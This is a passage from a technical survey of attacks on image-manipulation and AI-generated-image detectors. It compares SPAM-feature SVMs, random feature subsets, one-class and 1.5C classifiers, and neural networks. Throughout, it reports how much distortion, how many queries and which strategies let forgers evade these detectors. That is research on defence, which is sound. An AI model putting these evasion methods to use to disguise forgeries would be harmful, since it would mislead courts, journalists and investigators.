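Chen and colleagues then attacked the pixels, using the method that measures how each pixel affects the score. The detectors with 20 features missed 36% to 55% of the attacked equalized images and 29% to 59% of the attacked median-filtered ones, depending on how far past the full-feature detector's boundary the attacker went. The full-feature detectors had missed all of them. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who goes well past the boundary still has roughly an even chance of disguising a single photograph.

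Chen and colleagues conclude that the chance of a successful attack drops to less than 0.4, but this holds only for attacks with little or no margin. Even with the largest margin they tested, the attack on the 3 × 3 median filter changed the picture by the equivalent of only one grey level in every fourth pixel. An attacker can easily accept a change that small, and they did not test how much more successful the attack would be with a larger margin.

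They suggest that a failure rate like this may be enough to discourage an attacker who can't risk failing, such as, perhaps, a forger whose evidence will go before a court. Someone who posts doctored pictures under throwaway accounts loses little if a picture is detected.

The rates are also averages over 100 draws, whereas an analyst uses only one. Detectors built on different subsets of 20 features could differ a good deal in how well they resist the same attack, and the averages don't show by how much.

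#### Putting the features on the same scale

Chen and colleagues repeated some of the tests after dividing every feature by its standard deviation in the training set. Under the model, this should help because it makes the variances equal. In tests where the attacker could change the feature vector directly, the missed detection rate for equalization dropped sharply once the detector used fewer than about 600 of the 686 features, if the attack stopped at the boundary. If the attack stopped at a probability of 0.1, the sharp drop came below about 400 features. The analyst could keep more than half of the features and benefit in both cases.

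The attack also became harder. For the 3 × 3 median filter, pushing the probability from 0.5 to 0.45 took many steps and changed the feature vector by about 62% of its length, so Chen and colleagues did not go further. For the 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 median filters, they reported results only for features that had not been rescaled. These filters separate the two classes so widely that an attack of the wrong length does less to protect the detector, and the analyst needed a smaller subset of features than for the 3 × 3 filter.

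There is less evidence from attacks on pixels. Chen and colleagues ran one such test with rescaled features, for equalization with no safety margin, and found the detector considerably more secure than with unscaled features.

### Random features from a neural network

Training determines a neural network's features, so the analyst does not choose them. In *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea by splitting a trained network in two. The first part turns an image patch into a list of 1,728 or 3,200 numbers, depending on the network. The analyst selects K of these at random and trains a new classifier on them, either a small neural network or an SVM. The attacker doesn't know about these changes and attacks the original network.

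They tested two networks on 64 × 64 pixel patches from RAISE, with detectors for shrinking, 5 × 5 median filtering and adaptive histogram equalization. Three standard attacks fooled the original networks 98% to 100% of the time, usually with a PSNR above 60 dB. For each K they trained 50 detectors on different random subsets.

The table shows some of the results when the new classifier was a small neural network. "All" means the new classifier used every feature, so the only protection was retraining on a smaller set of patches. The first three numeric columns give the share of attacked patches that the new detector still recognised as manipulated, and the last gives its accuracy on unattacked patches of both classes.

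| Network, operation and attack | All | K = 30 | K = 10 | Accuracy without attack, K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallower network, shrinking, fast gradient sign | 0.6% | 43.4% | 55.7% | 97.0% |
| Shallower network, median filter, fast gradient sign | 4.3% | 30.8% | 44.5% | 96.8% |
| Shallower network, median filter, projected gradient descent | 81.9% | 79.7% | 80.6% | 96.8% |
| Deeper network, median filter, fast gradient sign | 13.7% | 30.0% | 44.3% | 99.4% |
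| Deeper network, shrinking, projected gradient descent | 89.8% | 81.8% | 71.9% | 92.7% |

Both attacks follow the network's gradient in repeated steps, and projected gradient descent also limits how much each pixel may change. In the first two rows, where the attack carried over to the retrained classifier, using a small random subset of the features stopped about a third to a half of the attacks. In the third row, retraining alone stopped most attacks, and drawing a random subset added nothing. In the last row, the attack already failed 90% of the time, and drawing a subset made the detector less accurate both with and without the attack.

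Replacing the network's final part with an SVM also protected the detector in some cases. It didn't help the shallower network's median-filter detector against L-BFGS, another standard attack. There, an SVM using all the features recognised 5% of attacked patches. Using 30 random features instead raised this to 51%, but lowered accuracy without an attack from 98.0% to 94.5%.

These results make it hard to say how much of the protection comes from secrecy. *Resisting Deep Learning Models Against Adversarial Attack Transferability via Feature Randomization* (2022) later reported that random features still worked when the attacker knew which ones the analyst had drawn. If so, some of the protection probably comes from the difference between the network the attacker targeted and the one the analyst uses, which exists even without secrecy.

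This protection may not hold against a stronger attack. In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* (2020), Li, Tondi and colleagues attacked median-filter detectors and required each altered image to be misclassified by a larger margin. The share of attacks that also fooled a different network rose from 0–27% to 84–97%, with a PSNR above 40 dB. They left testing on randomised defences to future work.

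### Attackers who expect a random draw

So far the attackers have aimed at a detector that the analyst doesn't use. An attacker who knows about the random draw can instead look for a change that fools most of the detectors the analyst might have drawn. In the example with two related features, they could move the image along the line between the two class averages instead of taking the shortest route. Subtracting 1.2 times the mean vector (2, 1) from the image gives −0.4 and −0.2, and the detectors that use either feature or both all accept the result. This moves the features about 1.7 times as far as before, a moderate increase for an attack that doesn't need the key.

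Chen and colleagues tested a related attack in which the attacker knows k, trains 50 or 100 SVMs on random subsets of k features, and attacks their average score. The attack improved as the number of SVMs grew. For equalization, the attack with 100 SVMs was about as effective as attacking the full-feature detector, though it was somewhat less effective for median filtering. Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the defence also withstands more elaborate attacks.

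The test is weaker evidence than that because it covered only attacks on feature vectors, and only features that had not been rescaled. With unscaled features, the attack's direction has less error for averaging to correct. The defence worked best with rescaled features because the attack pointed in the wrong direction, so attacking the average might improve the attack most there, but nobody tested this. Chen and colleagues also did not explore other options, such as attacking only the k features that seem most important.

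The number of possible subsets is also a poor measure of security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an exponentially large set of random choices may not make an attack exponentially harder, because an image that fools a moderate number of them often fools the rest. An attacker who averages 100 detectors samples only a tiny fraction of the 10³⁸ possible 20-feature subsets, but doesn't need to find the right one, only a change that works on most of them. Even without averaging, the ordinary attack succeeded on a third to a half of the images.

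Defences that randomise the image rather than the features have done badly against attackers who plan for them. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-tested a defence that applies random transformations to a picture before classifying it. A stronger attack cut its accuracy from 89% to 6% on Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs in ten categories. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, accuracy fell from 81% to 30%, which was still substantially better than no defence. These defences make new random choices for each picture, whereas Chen and colleagues' analyst chooses features at random once and keeps them. The results show how attackers can weaken a defence by optimising against the whole range of random choices, but they don't show how many SPAM detectors would fail.

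### Submitting pictures to the secret detector

Chen and colleagues exclude attackers who can query the detector from their analysis. The pixel-measuring attack would work on a secret detector that displays its score, but it needs at least one query per pixel, which any operator would notice.

Newer attacks need far fewer queries. *Take Fake as Real* (2024) describes an attack on FatFormer, a detector of AI-generated images, that needed an average of 119 to 167 queries, depending on the image collection. Three older methods needed between 178 and 971. FatFormer's features are not secret, but hiding them would not by itself prevent the attack, which relies on the detector's answers and not its internal workings.

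A forger may be able to query a detector without official access to it. In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) describe a platform that labels synthetic videos automatically, where a forger can upload slightly altered versions until one appears without a label. They calculate that a detector with 99.9% accuracy would fail after 1,000 versions on average. This assumes that the verdicts are independent, but slightly altered copies of one picture tend to get the same verdict. However, a forger who learns from each verdict may need fewer attempts, as the attack on FatFormer shows.

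The analyst could draw a new subset of features for every submission, which would make it harder to learn anything from the detector's answers. However, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that an attacker can then submit the same picture repeatedly. If a detector classifies a picture correctly with probability p each time, the chance that it is right N times in a row is pᴺ. For example, an attacked picture with a 36% chance of passing a freshly drawn detector has a 1 − 0.64⁵, or 89%, chance of passing at least once in five submissions. With a fixed subset, the picture gets the same verdict every time.

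Lucas and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, the defence was less robust to repeated attempts when it drew new noise each time than when it reused the same noise. New noise also doesn't reliably stop an attacker from learning from repeated queries. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) examined a defence that adds noise to a network's internal features. An attacker could weaken it by submitting each image five or ten times and averaging the answers, even with the same total number of queries.

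A fixed secret subset therefore seems the better choice, as long as the analyst limits who can query the detector and how often. Leibowicz and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, monitoring accounts for sudden increases in use, and delaying any visible reaction to a detected picture so that the forger learns less from it. They also advise reserving the strongest detectors for the most important cases, because each use can reveal something to a well-resourced opponent.

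### Hiding the task as well as the features

In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the attacker's surrogate and the real detector are both trained to detect median filtering, so a change that makes an image look less filtered to one often has the same effect on the other. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) also keep secret what the detector's networks are trained to predict. Their system identifies which AI generator produced an image. A secret key selects 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a 256 × 256 picture, with a different selection for each generator. For each generator, the analyst trains a network to predict those 32 values from the whole image. Each network makes smaller errors on images from its own generator, so the system picks the generator whose network has the lowest error.

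Without the key, an attacker can train similar networks on guessed positions, but those networks solve a different problem. On face images from 12 generators, the system identified the correct generator 99.2% of the time. Attackers who knew everything except the key made it name the wrong generator for 0.5% of images. An ordinary neural network with no secrets was 98.4% accurate before the attack and failed on every attacked image.

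Yao and Juarez also tested something closer to random feature selection. They took a published method that uses 63 frequency statistics and hid some of them from the attacker. The variants became much less accurate as the number of visible statistics fell:

| Visible statistics | Hidden statistics | Accuracy without attack | Successful attacks on the visible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0 | 94% | 100% |
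| 32 | 31 | 77% | 76% |
| 16 | 47 | 61% | 80% |
| 8 | 55 | 43% | 69% |
| 4 | 59 | 36% | 40% |

They conclude that hiding part of a public method is not enough. SPAM detectors did better in this respect, since 20 of the 686 features still gave almost perfect results without an attack. The SPAM set is more than ten times as large as the other study's feature set, and detecting one known filter is easier than telling 12 generators apart. Both studies found, however, that attacks often still work when the attacker knows the rest of the method.

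Yao and Juarez tested the effect of a partial leak by giving the attacker some of the 32 secret positions. Attacks succeeded on 1.2% of images when the attacker knew 8 positions, 16% with 16, 29% with 24, and 69% with all 32.

Yao and Juarez did not test the system against attackers who can query the detector or steal the key, and all their images are faces. They also chose a problem in which the analyst can produce unlimited training images from each generator. Nobody has shown that predicting secret pixels would reveal a median filter or a resized photograph.

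### Whether a court could accept a secret key

Böhme and Kirchner write that keeping forensic techniques secret is "determined to fail", because any advantage is temporary and highly uncertain. They argue that court experts would learn a technique while scrutinising it, an objection that applies to a detector whose whole design is secret. Cryptographers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the opponent knows the system and that only the key is secret. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) applies this principle to neural networks, and Chen and colleagues' scheme follows the same pattern. An expert could examine the SPAM features, the SVM and the training photographs, and measure the error rates of a hundred random feature subsets, without learning which subset the examiner uses.

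That would establish how reliable the method is in general. To check the verdict on the street photograph, though, the expert would need the detector that produced it, including the list of features. Disclosing the list then does little harm to the case, because the editor has already finished the forgery. Afterwards, the laboratory can draw a new subset and retrain the SVM. A key of this kind protects one case at a time, and works less well for a laboratory that uses the same subset for years in cases that require disclosing it.

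If an examiner draws a new subset of features for each case, each draw gives a detector with slightly different error rates. An average over many draws therefore doesn't fully answer a lawyer who asks about the detector used in a particular case. An examiner could also keep drawing until some subset gave the desired verdict. To rule this out, the examiner would have to record the draw before testing the photograph.

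Secrecy also affects people outside the courtroom. Leibowicz and colleagues argue that if developers share detectors too little, fewer researchers will improve them and most of the journalists and investigators who need them will not get the latest versions. A detector that outsiders cannot test may also be less accurate than its owner believes. In Facebook's 2020 competition for detecting manipulated videos, two leading entries were about 82% and 83% accurate on videos that Facebook had made, but only 65% and 57% accurate on videos from real users, who had not set out to evade detection.

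The choice of features is easier to keep secret in an investigation than in court. Detectives who treat the detector's output as a lead don't have to disclose which features it used, and the person who edited the image can't learn much about those features as long as the output stays within the investigation.

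## Enclosing the pristine images with one-class classifiers

A secret choice of features protects the analyst only until someone discloses it. If the editor of the street photograph gets the whole detector, including every parameter, the analyst can't prevent evasion but can still try to make it harder by shrinking the region of feature space that counts as pristine.

### Empty space has to belong to some class

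Suppose a detector uses one feature, which takes values between 2 and 3 in pristine photographs and between 6 and 7 in median-filtered ones. A two-class classifier puts its boundary near the middle, at 4.5. An attacker can then make a filtered photograph with a value of 6 pass by lowering the value by only 1.5, to one that no training photograph has. The classifier would also call a value of −50 pristine. Training doesn't correct this, because no training images have such values and so there are no errors to penalise.

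Barni and colleagues consider how an SVM trained to separate pristine from median-filtered photographs would classify a line drawing or a cartoon. Its answer would very likely be more or less random, depending on how its boundary happens to extend into a region with no training examples. This hardly matters in ordinary use, since few people submit such images to a median-filter detector. But an attacker can deliberately move a forgery into such a region, and with 686 features nearly all of the space is empty.

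The analyst could instead accept only values between 1.9 and 3.1. The attacker then has to lower the filtered photograph's value by 2.9, almost twice as much as before, and a value of −50 is no longer accepted. However, a genuine photograph with an unusual value of 3.2 now causes a false alarm.

### The one-class SVM

A one-class SVM draws this kind of closed region in any number of dimensions, using examples of one class only. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, describe the task as finding a simple region such that a new example from the same source falls outside it with at most a chosen probability. For pristine images the score is

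f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ

where K is the same Gaussian kernel as before, the weights αᵢ are zero or positive, and ρ is a positive constant. The SVM accepts x when the score is positive. Far away from every training image all the kernel values are close to zero, so the score is close to −ρ and the SVM rejects x, whereas an ordinary SVM accepts such a point if its constant b is negative.

Two parameters control the region. The parameter ν (nu) limits the share of training images that may fall outside it, so ν = 0.05 allows at most 5%. The kernel parameter γ sets how far each training image's influence reaches. For example, two pristine training images might lie 2 units apart on a line, with equal weights and the boundary passing through both. With γ = 0.1, the point halfway between them has an average similarity of 0.905 to the two images, and the threshold ρ is 0.835, so the SVM accepts it.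 With γ = 2, the similarity drops to 0.135 and the threshold to 0.500, so the SVM rejects the midpoint and accepts almost nothing except the two images.

One-class classifiers are less accurate because they never learn what the manipulation looks like. An SVM trained only on pristine photographs flags any departure from them, so it may reject an unusual but genuine picture and accept a filtered one that is otherwise typical. In Barni and colleagues' tests on the RAISE photographs, the one-class SVM for pristine images had areas under the ROC curve of 0.96 for resizing, 0.99 for median filtering and 0.95 for adaptive histogram equalization. The ordinary SVM had an area of 1 for all three.

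Its accuracy also fell with stronger JPEG compression. For resizing, it dropped from 0.87 at quality 98 to 0.71 at quality 85, where the ordinary SVM still reached 0.90. A tight region around uncompressed photographs probably excludes many compressed ones, whether or not anyone edited them.

### One and a half classes

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, proposed combining both kinds of classifier. Their 1.5C classifier, short for one-and-a-half-class, works in two stages:

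1. Three classifiers score the same feature vector. One is an ordinary two-class classifier, one is a one-class classifier trained on legitimate examples, and one is a one-class classifier trained on malicious examples.
2. A final one-class classifier takes the three scores as its only input. Its training data are the scores of legitimate examples, and it accepts whatever resembles them.

The method uses a two-class classifier for accuracy and one-class classifiers to detect inputs unlike the training data. An analyst who trains on attacked images has to guess which attacks to expect. This method requires no such guess, because it assumes that a malicious input could appear anywhere in feature space.

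Biggio and colleagues tested this on spam and on malicious PDF files, with false alarms below 1%. On spam, the one-class SVMs alone did very badly even without an attack, while the combination was about as good as the two-class SVM. As the attacker changed more words, the two-class SVM's detection rate dropped steeply and the combination's dropped more gradually. The one-class SVMs did somewhat better on PDF files, where they caught more than the two-class SVM once the attacker had added enough keywords. The combination still beat both under attack. The pattern held when the attacker had only a surrogate trained on a fifth as much data as the real detector.

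Barni and colleagues applied the design to images in 2019, using SVMs for all four classifiers and the 686 SPAM features as input. Since the attacker wants a missed detection, they weighted missed detections more heavily than false alarms. They chose ν and γ for the first two one-class SVMs by minimising 0.2 P_fa + 0.8 P_md, and used weights of 0.1 and 0.9 for the final classifier. They wanted a small region around the pristine images and a large one around the manipulated images. Choosing these settings therefore still required manipulated examples, even for the classifiers trained only on pristine ones.

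Without an attack, the 1.5C classifier had an area under the curve of 0.99 for each of the three operations, against 1 for the ordinary SVM. It kept most of the SVM's robustness. At JPEG quality 85, its accuracy on resizing was 0.88, two points below the SVM. With faint random noise, it did better than the SVM at every noise level (0.93 against 0.87 at the weakest, 0.83 against 0.74 at the strongest).

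These numbers don't reflect that a verdict of H1 is harder to interpret when it comes from a 1.5C classifier. A verdict of H1 from an ordinary detector is supposed to mean that it found the trace it was designed to detect. A 1.5C classifier can also flag a photograph just because it is unlike the training images, perhaps because it came from a phone that denoises heavily. An examiner who reports such a verdict should check which of the three scores caused it.

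### What the attacker pays

Barni and colleagues' attack on the ordinary SVM never fooled the 1.5C classifier. They tried it on 100 images for each operation, so a true success rate of up to about 3% is still possible. They also stopped modifying each image as soon as the SVM's classification changed. The result applies to an editor who knows about SPAM features, copies the usual classifier and assumes that fooling the copy is enough. They didn't test whether pushing the image well past the SVM's boundary would have worked better.

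Attacks on the 1.5C classifier itself always succeeded, but they made larger changes to the images than attacks on the SVM did, and most images needed several rounds instead of one.

| Operation | MSE, attack on the SVM | MSE, attack on the 1.5C classifier | Pixels changed, SVM | Pixels changed, 1.5C classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 15.1% | 25.1% |
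| Adaptive histogram equalization | 0.27 | 0.43 | 12.3% | 15.1% |

The squared error rose by a factor of 1.7 for resizing, 2.7 for median filtering and 1.6 for equalization. (The paper's commentary gives different ratios, which don't match its table.) Even the largest value, 0.60, corresponds to a PSNR of about 50 dB, so hardly anyone would see the difference.

Oddly, the 1.5C classifier accepted images that two of its three components mostly classified correctly. For resizing, only 1 of the 100 successful images fooled the one-class SVM for pristine images, and only 9 fooled the one for manipulated images. For median filtering, the figures were 20 and 21. Barni and colleagues took this as confirmation that closed regions are hard to enter, which is fair for the one-class SVMs. But combining three classifiers adds little protection if an attacker mainly has to fool one of them.

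### The comparison reverses further in

Lorch and colleagues revisited this in 2023, using the 50-feature variant of SPAM, patches of 512 × 512 pixels, and their stronger attack with the smooth approximation. They tested the detector at several safety margins as well as at the boundary. The table gives the average root mean squared change needed to hide enlargement. The last column covers their repaired version, described later.

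| Safety margin | Ordinary SVM | 1.5C classifier | Logical-and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.264 |
| 1 | 0.282 | 0.236 | 0.280 |
| 25 | 0.304 | 0.268 | 0.306 |
| 50 | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.343 |
| 75 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.407 |
| 90 | 0.355 | 0.329 | 0.476 |

At margin 0, evading the 1.5C classifier takes 16% more distortion than evading the SVM, which agrees with the 2019 result of Barni and colleagues, who tested only that margin. At every other margin it takes less. The older attack, which measures distortion in the pixels, shows the same reversal (0.244 for the 1.5C classifier against 0.207 for the SVM at margin 0, and 0.396 against 0.496 at margin 90), so the new attack isn't the cause.

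Each margin corresponds to a false alarm rate, so an analyst who can accept 1% false alarms is better off with an ordinary SVM and a stricter threshold than with a 1.5C classifier at the same rate.

The component classifiers showed the same odd result as before. At margin 0, all 100 attacked patches fooled the two-class SVM and 77 fooled the one-class SVM for manipulated images, but only 19 fooled the one-class SVM for pristine images. The final classifier still accepted the other 81.

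### Why the final classifier accepts them

Lorch and colleagues attribute the problem to the final one-class SVM, specifically to the scale of its inputs and the size and shape of the region it accepts.

#### Scores on different scales

The final SVM compares two images by the distance between their sets of three scores, with the same γ for all three. If the images' two-class scores differ by 5 and their one-class scores by 0.05, the squared differences are 25 and 0.0025, so the one-class score barely affects the distance. In the detector for Gaussian blur, the one-class scores were almost two orders of magnitude smaller than the two-class score. They had very little effect on the final SVM, and the 1.5C classifier was about as easy to evade as the ordinary SVM.

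#### A region that is too large

The final SVM's settings were chosen by their weighted error on pristine images and unattacked manipulated ones. These two groups lie far apart, so even a very loose region around the pristine scores gives few errors, and the search does not favour a tighter one. For enlargement, the region even included points that all three component classifiers classify as manipulated.

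Barni and colleagues' settings fit this diagnosis. For every operation, they chose ν = γ = 2⁻¹⁰ by grid search, the smallest values on their grid. With 700 pristine images in the final SVM's training set, this ν allows fewer than one image to fall outside the region, and this γ makes the kernel extremely wide. They took these values as a sign that the SVM was unlikely to overfit. That may be true, but a loose region also helps an attacker.

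#### A region with its peak in the middle

A one-class SVM of this kind gives its highest score at the centre of its region. Suppose pristine photographs have two-class scores spread evenly between −1 and −3, where a lower score means more clearly pristine. To reach a margin of 90 against the ordinary SVM, the attacker has to get the score down to −2.8. The final one-class SVM gives its highest score at about −2, in the middle of the pristine examples, so an attacker who wants a large margin can stop there. It may also reject a score of −5 as unfamiliar, but this helps the analyst little because an image with such a score is hard for an attacker to produce.

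Lorch and colleagues think this is why the comparison reverses. At larger margins the attacker moves toward the middle of the region, where the component classifiers give only moderate scores.

### Accepting an image only if all three agree

They fix this by replacing the final SVM with a rule that counts an image as pristine only if each of the three scores is on the pristine side of its own cut-off.

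They first divide each score by its standard deviation so that no score dominates the others. In the strict version of the rule, they then place each cut-off so that the 1% of pristine training images with the worst scores fall outside it. Together, the three cut-offs reject between 1% and 3% of those images, depending on how much the rejected groups overlap. The analyst can move each cut-off separately, which is not possible with an SVM's curved region.

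A strict yes-or-no rule has no slope for an attacker to follow, which could make the detector look stronger in tests than it is. For the experiments they therefore use a smooth version, which accepts when

σ(s(d₁ − t₁)) × σ(s(d₂ − t₂)) × σ(s(d₃ − t₃)) ≥ b

Here the dᵢ are the rescaled scores, with higher meaning more pristine, the tᵢ are the cut-offs, s sets the steepness, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises from 0 to 1. With s = 5, an image that clears each cut-off by 1 gets 0.993³, or 0.98. If one score instead falls 0.2 short of its cut-off, its factor and the product both drop to 0.27. With b = 0.5, the two good scores can't make up for the bad one. In the comparison, they chose b to match the false alarm rate of the original 1.5C classifier on a separate set of images.

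The logical-and classifier lost little accuracy. On 5,000 test patches, half of them enlarged, it made about 12 errors, compared with about 6 for the original 1.5C classifier and none for the ordinary SVM. It took more distortion to evade than the original 1.5C classifier at every margin. From margin 25 upwards, every successful attack had to fool all three components, as intended.

### Where the repair doesn't help

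At margin 1 the logical-and classifier is no better than the ordinary SVM (0.280 against 0.282), and at margin 25 the two are practically tied. Requiring a good one-class score rejects some pristine images, so the two-class threshold has to be slightly looser to keep the false alarm rate the same, and this helps the attacker.

The lead over the SVM grows to 7% at margin 50 and 34% at margin 90. It matters only against attackers who choose such margins voluntarily, because an analyst would have to reject at least half of all genuine photographs to force attackers to use them.

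An attacker who has the detector and stops at the decision boundary needs 0.264 to evade the logical-and classifier and 0.193 to evade the SVM. Changing the SVM's threshold is a simpler way to get much of that advantage. With a threshold that rejects 1% of pristine images, the SVM takes 0.282 to evade, but it raises more false alarms than the logical-and classifier, whose 12 errors amount to at most 0.5% of the pristine patches.

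The repair worked less well for median filtering, the operation in the street photograph. The one-class SVM for pristine images was only 95.1% accurate there and rejected many genuine patches. To keep false alarms down, the combined rule had to accept patches that this component mildly rejected, and at margins 0 and 1 it was easier to evade than the ordinary SVM. At higher margins it was the hardest of the three detectors to evade. For blur, where the original 1.5C classifier had not used two of its inputs, the repaired version was clearly harder to evade than the other two.

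Lorch and colleagues suggest training the component classifiers to reject fewer pristine images, even if each then misses more manipulated images, since another component may catch those. They leave this to future work.

### Every version still falls

When Lorch and colleagues gave the attacker perfect knowledge, the attacks succeeded on at least 97 of 100 patches against each of these detectors.

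The largest distortion in the table, 0.476, is still small. Allowing for the variation among patches, it corresponds to an average MSE of about 0.25, the same as changing one pixel in four by a single grey level. Lorch and colleagues argue that more distortion gives the analyst a better chance of spotting the attack, which is plausible, but they did not test whether a person or another detector would notice a change of this size.

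The distortion figures may also make the defence look more secure than it is, because the logical-and rule is awkward to attack. It is so steep that the attack had to be run on the logarithm of its score. The pixel-measuring attack had already overstated the distortion needed to evade the plain SVM. A better attack could shrink or close the gap between the three detectors.

### Enclosing the generated images instead

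The most similar recent work detects AI-generated images, but it encloses the generated images instead of the real ones. Many image generators contain an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. An autoencoder usually rebuilds images from its own generator more accurately than photographs, so several detectors call an image generated if the rebuilding error is low and real otherwise.

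An attacker then only has to leave the closed region, in any direction. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, do this either by pushing the image's code away from its original value or by directly increasing the difference between the image and its rebuilt copy. They varied the limit on the change from 1 to 10 grey levels per pixel and tested 300 generated images against 100 RAISE photographs. As the limit rose, the area under the curve fell substantially for all three detectors they tried. The same altered images worked against each detector and remained effective after compression or blurring. Adding an upper limit on the reconstruction error would enclose the "real" side as well, but an attacker could presumably stop at an error typical of real photographs.

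Hashmi and colleagues use rebuilding errors for a more modest claim. Their detector certifies an image as authentic only if no known generator can reproduce it faithfully, and otherwise gives no verdict. They set its threshold so that the detector certifies at most 1% of generated images. They then attack their own generated images, changing each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, and raise the threshold until the 1% limit holds again. For one generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this raised the threshold only from 0.0365 to 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1.

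That small shift is hard to reconcile with how easily Demchenko and colleagues raised the reconstruction error. Hashmi and colleagues run each image back through the whole generator and not just the autoencoder, which may be harder to fool. But their attack has to rely on approximate gradients, and the history of the 1.5C classifier is a reason to suspect that the attack was too weak before trusting the defence. They say that a stronger optimiser or a new kind of attack may get past the threshold, and that the defender would then have to recalibrate.

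Their method can also certify fewer images as generators improve. Of 3,000 images collected from Reddit, a generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116, but generators from 2024 failed to reproduce only 55 to 79.

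## Hand-designed features and neural networks under attack

Researchers chose the statistics behind the SPAM features by hand. A neural network learns its own statistics during training, and most new detectors are now networks. This has not made detection secure, because an attacker who has the detector can usually fool a network with smaller changes than it takes to fool an SVM with SPAM features. Without the detector, the attacker still has to attack a surrogate and rely on the attack transferring.

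### Filters that come from training

The first layer of a convolutional network, much like the first step of the SPAM calculation, slides a small grid of weights over the image and outputs a weighted sum at every position. Pevný and colleagues fixed the weights for SPAM at 1 and −1, whereas a network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them, along with the weights of all later layers, to reduce the error on the training images.

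This procedure does not force a filter to suppress the scene, so in 2016 Bayar and Stamm built a network with a constrained first layer, described in *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* (Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, 2018). Each filter covers 5 × 5 pixels, its centre weight is −1, and the other weights must add up to 1. The filter therefore outputs the error in predicting the centre pixel from its neighbours. The hand-designed filters meet the same condition once rescaled. A weight of −1 on the centre and 1 on the right-hand neighbour gives the SPAM difference with its sign reversed. Dividing [1, −3, 3, −1] by 3 gives [1/3, −1, 1, −1/3], where the weights other than −1 add up to 1. Training can therefore choose the hand-designed filters or better ones.

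Cozzolino and colleagues rewrote the SPAM calculation as a neural network, replaced the SVM with a trainable layer, and fine-tuned the whole network on a small set of images. This training requires a differentiable soft assignment in place of rounding, so an attacker can compute exact gradients through the whole detector.

### How much the attacker has to change

In 2023, Lorch and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B0, a popular neural network at the time, on the same 512 × 512 patches as their SPAM detectors. It classified every test patch correctly for enlargement, blurring and median filtering. They then attacked it with the same 1,000-step search, stopping at the decision boundary. Hiding enlargement from EfficientNet-B0 required an average root mean squared change of 0.041, compared with 0.264 for the logical-and classifier, their hardened SPAM detector.

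A change of 0.041 corresponds to shifting about 440 of the patch's 262,144 pixels by one grey level, and 0.264 to shifting about 18,000. Hiding median filtering from the network required a change of 0.024, or roughly 150 pixels. Moving the patches' scores to the 90th percentile of pristine scores raised the change needed to evade the network to only 0.058 to 0.076, depending on the operation.

The hardening explains only part of this gap. Evading the ordinary SVM on enlarged images took a squared error of 0.193, still 22 times the error needed to evade the network. The attack may also have been less efficient against SPAM, since it had exact gradients for the network and approximate ones for the features. But replacing the older SPAM attack with this one had reduced the change needed by only 7% to 28%, so a gap of this size probably reflects a real difference between the two detectors.

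Barni and colleagues had found a much smaller difference in 2019, using Bayar and Stamm's network. It classifies patches of 128 × 128 pixels, and the verdict on the whole image depends on the scores of all its patches.

| Operation | MSE to fool the network | MSE to fool the ordinary SVM | Network's accuracy per patch | Network's area under the curve, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.055 | 0.10 | 97.8% | 1.00 |
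| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 0.094 | 0.22 | 81% | 0.98 |
| Adaptive histogram equalization | 0.347 | 0.27 | 86.9% | 0.93 |

For resizing and median filtering, fooling the SVM took about twice as much squared error as fooling the network. For equalization, the network took more, although all three figures are below those for the 1.5C classifier.

The comparison favored the SVM in two ways. First, to fool the network, the attacker had to get only half of the patches misclassified, and the attack chose the ones that were easiest to change. In an image of 1072 × 770 pixels, 24 of the 48 whole patches could stay untouched, whereas the SVM computes its features from the entire image. Second, the network was less accurate even without an attack. An accuracy of 81% would allow up to 38% of median-filtered patches to pass unaltered, in which case the attacker would need only another 12%. Because both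 differences make the network look easier to fool, they can't explain the equalization result.

The attack algorithm differed too. Barni and colleagues used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly changes the pixels that matter most to the network's decision. They report similar results with Tondi's pixel-domain attack, which extends their SVM attack to networks, so the choice of algorithm probably mattered less.

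Network depth may partly explain why the gap was so much larger in 2023. Bayar and Stamm's network has three convolutional layers, while EfficientNet-B0 is far deeper. Barni and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that deeper networks are easier to attack. However, the patch size, the voting and the strength of the attack also changed between the two experiments, and nobody has separated their effects.

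### Noise made for one detector and tried on others

In 2018, Gragnaniello and colleagues compared four detectors: an SVM using 50-feature-style SPAM statistics, Bayar and Stamm's constrained network, Cozzolino and colleagues' retrained SPAM network, and Xception, a general-purpose network with 42 layers. They cut 128 × 128 patches from photographs taken with nine devices, then trained the detectors on patches from six devices and tested them on patches from the other three.

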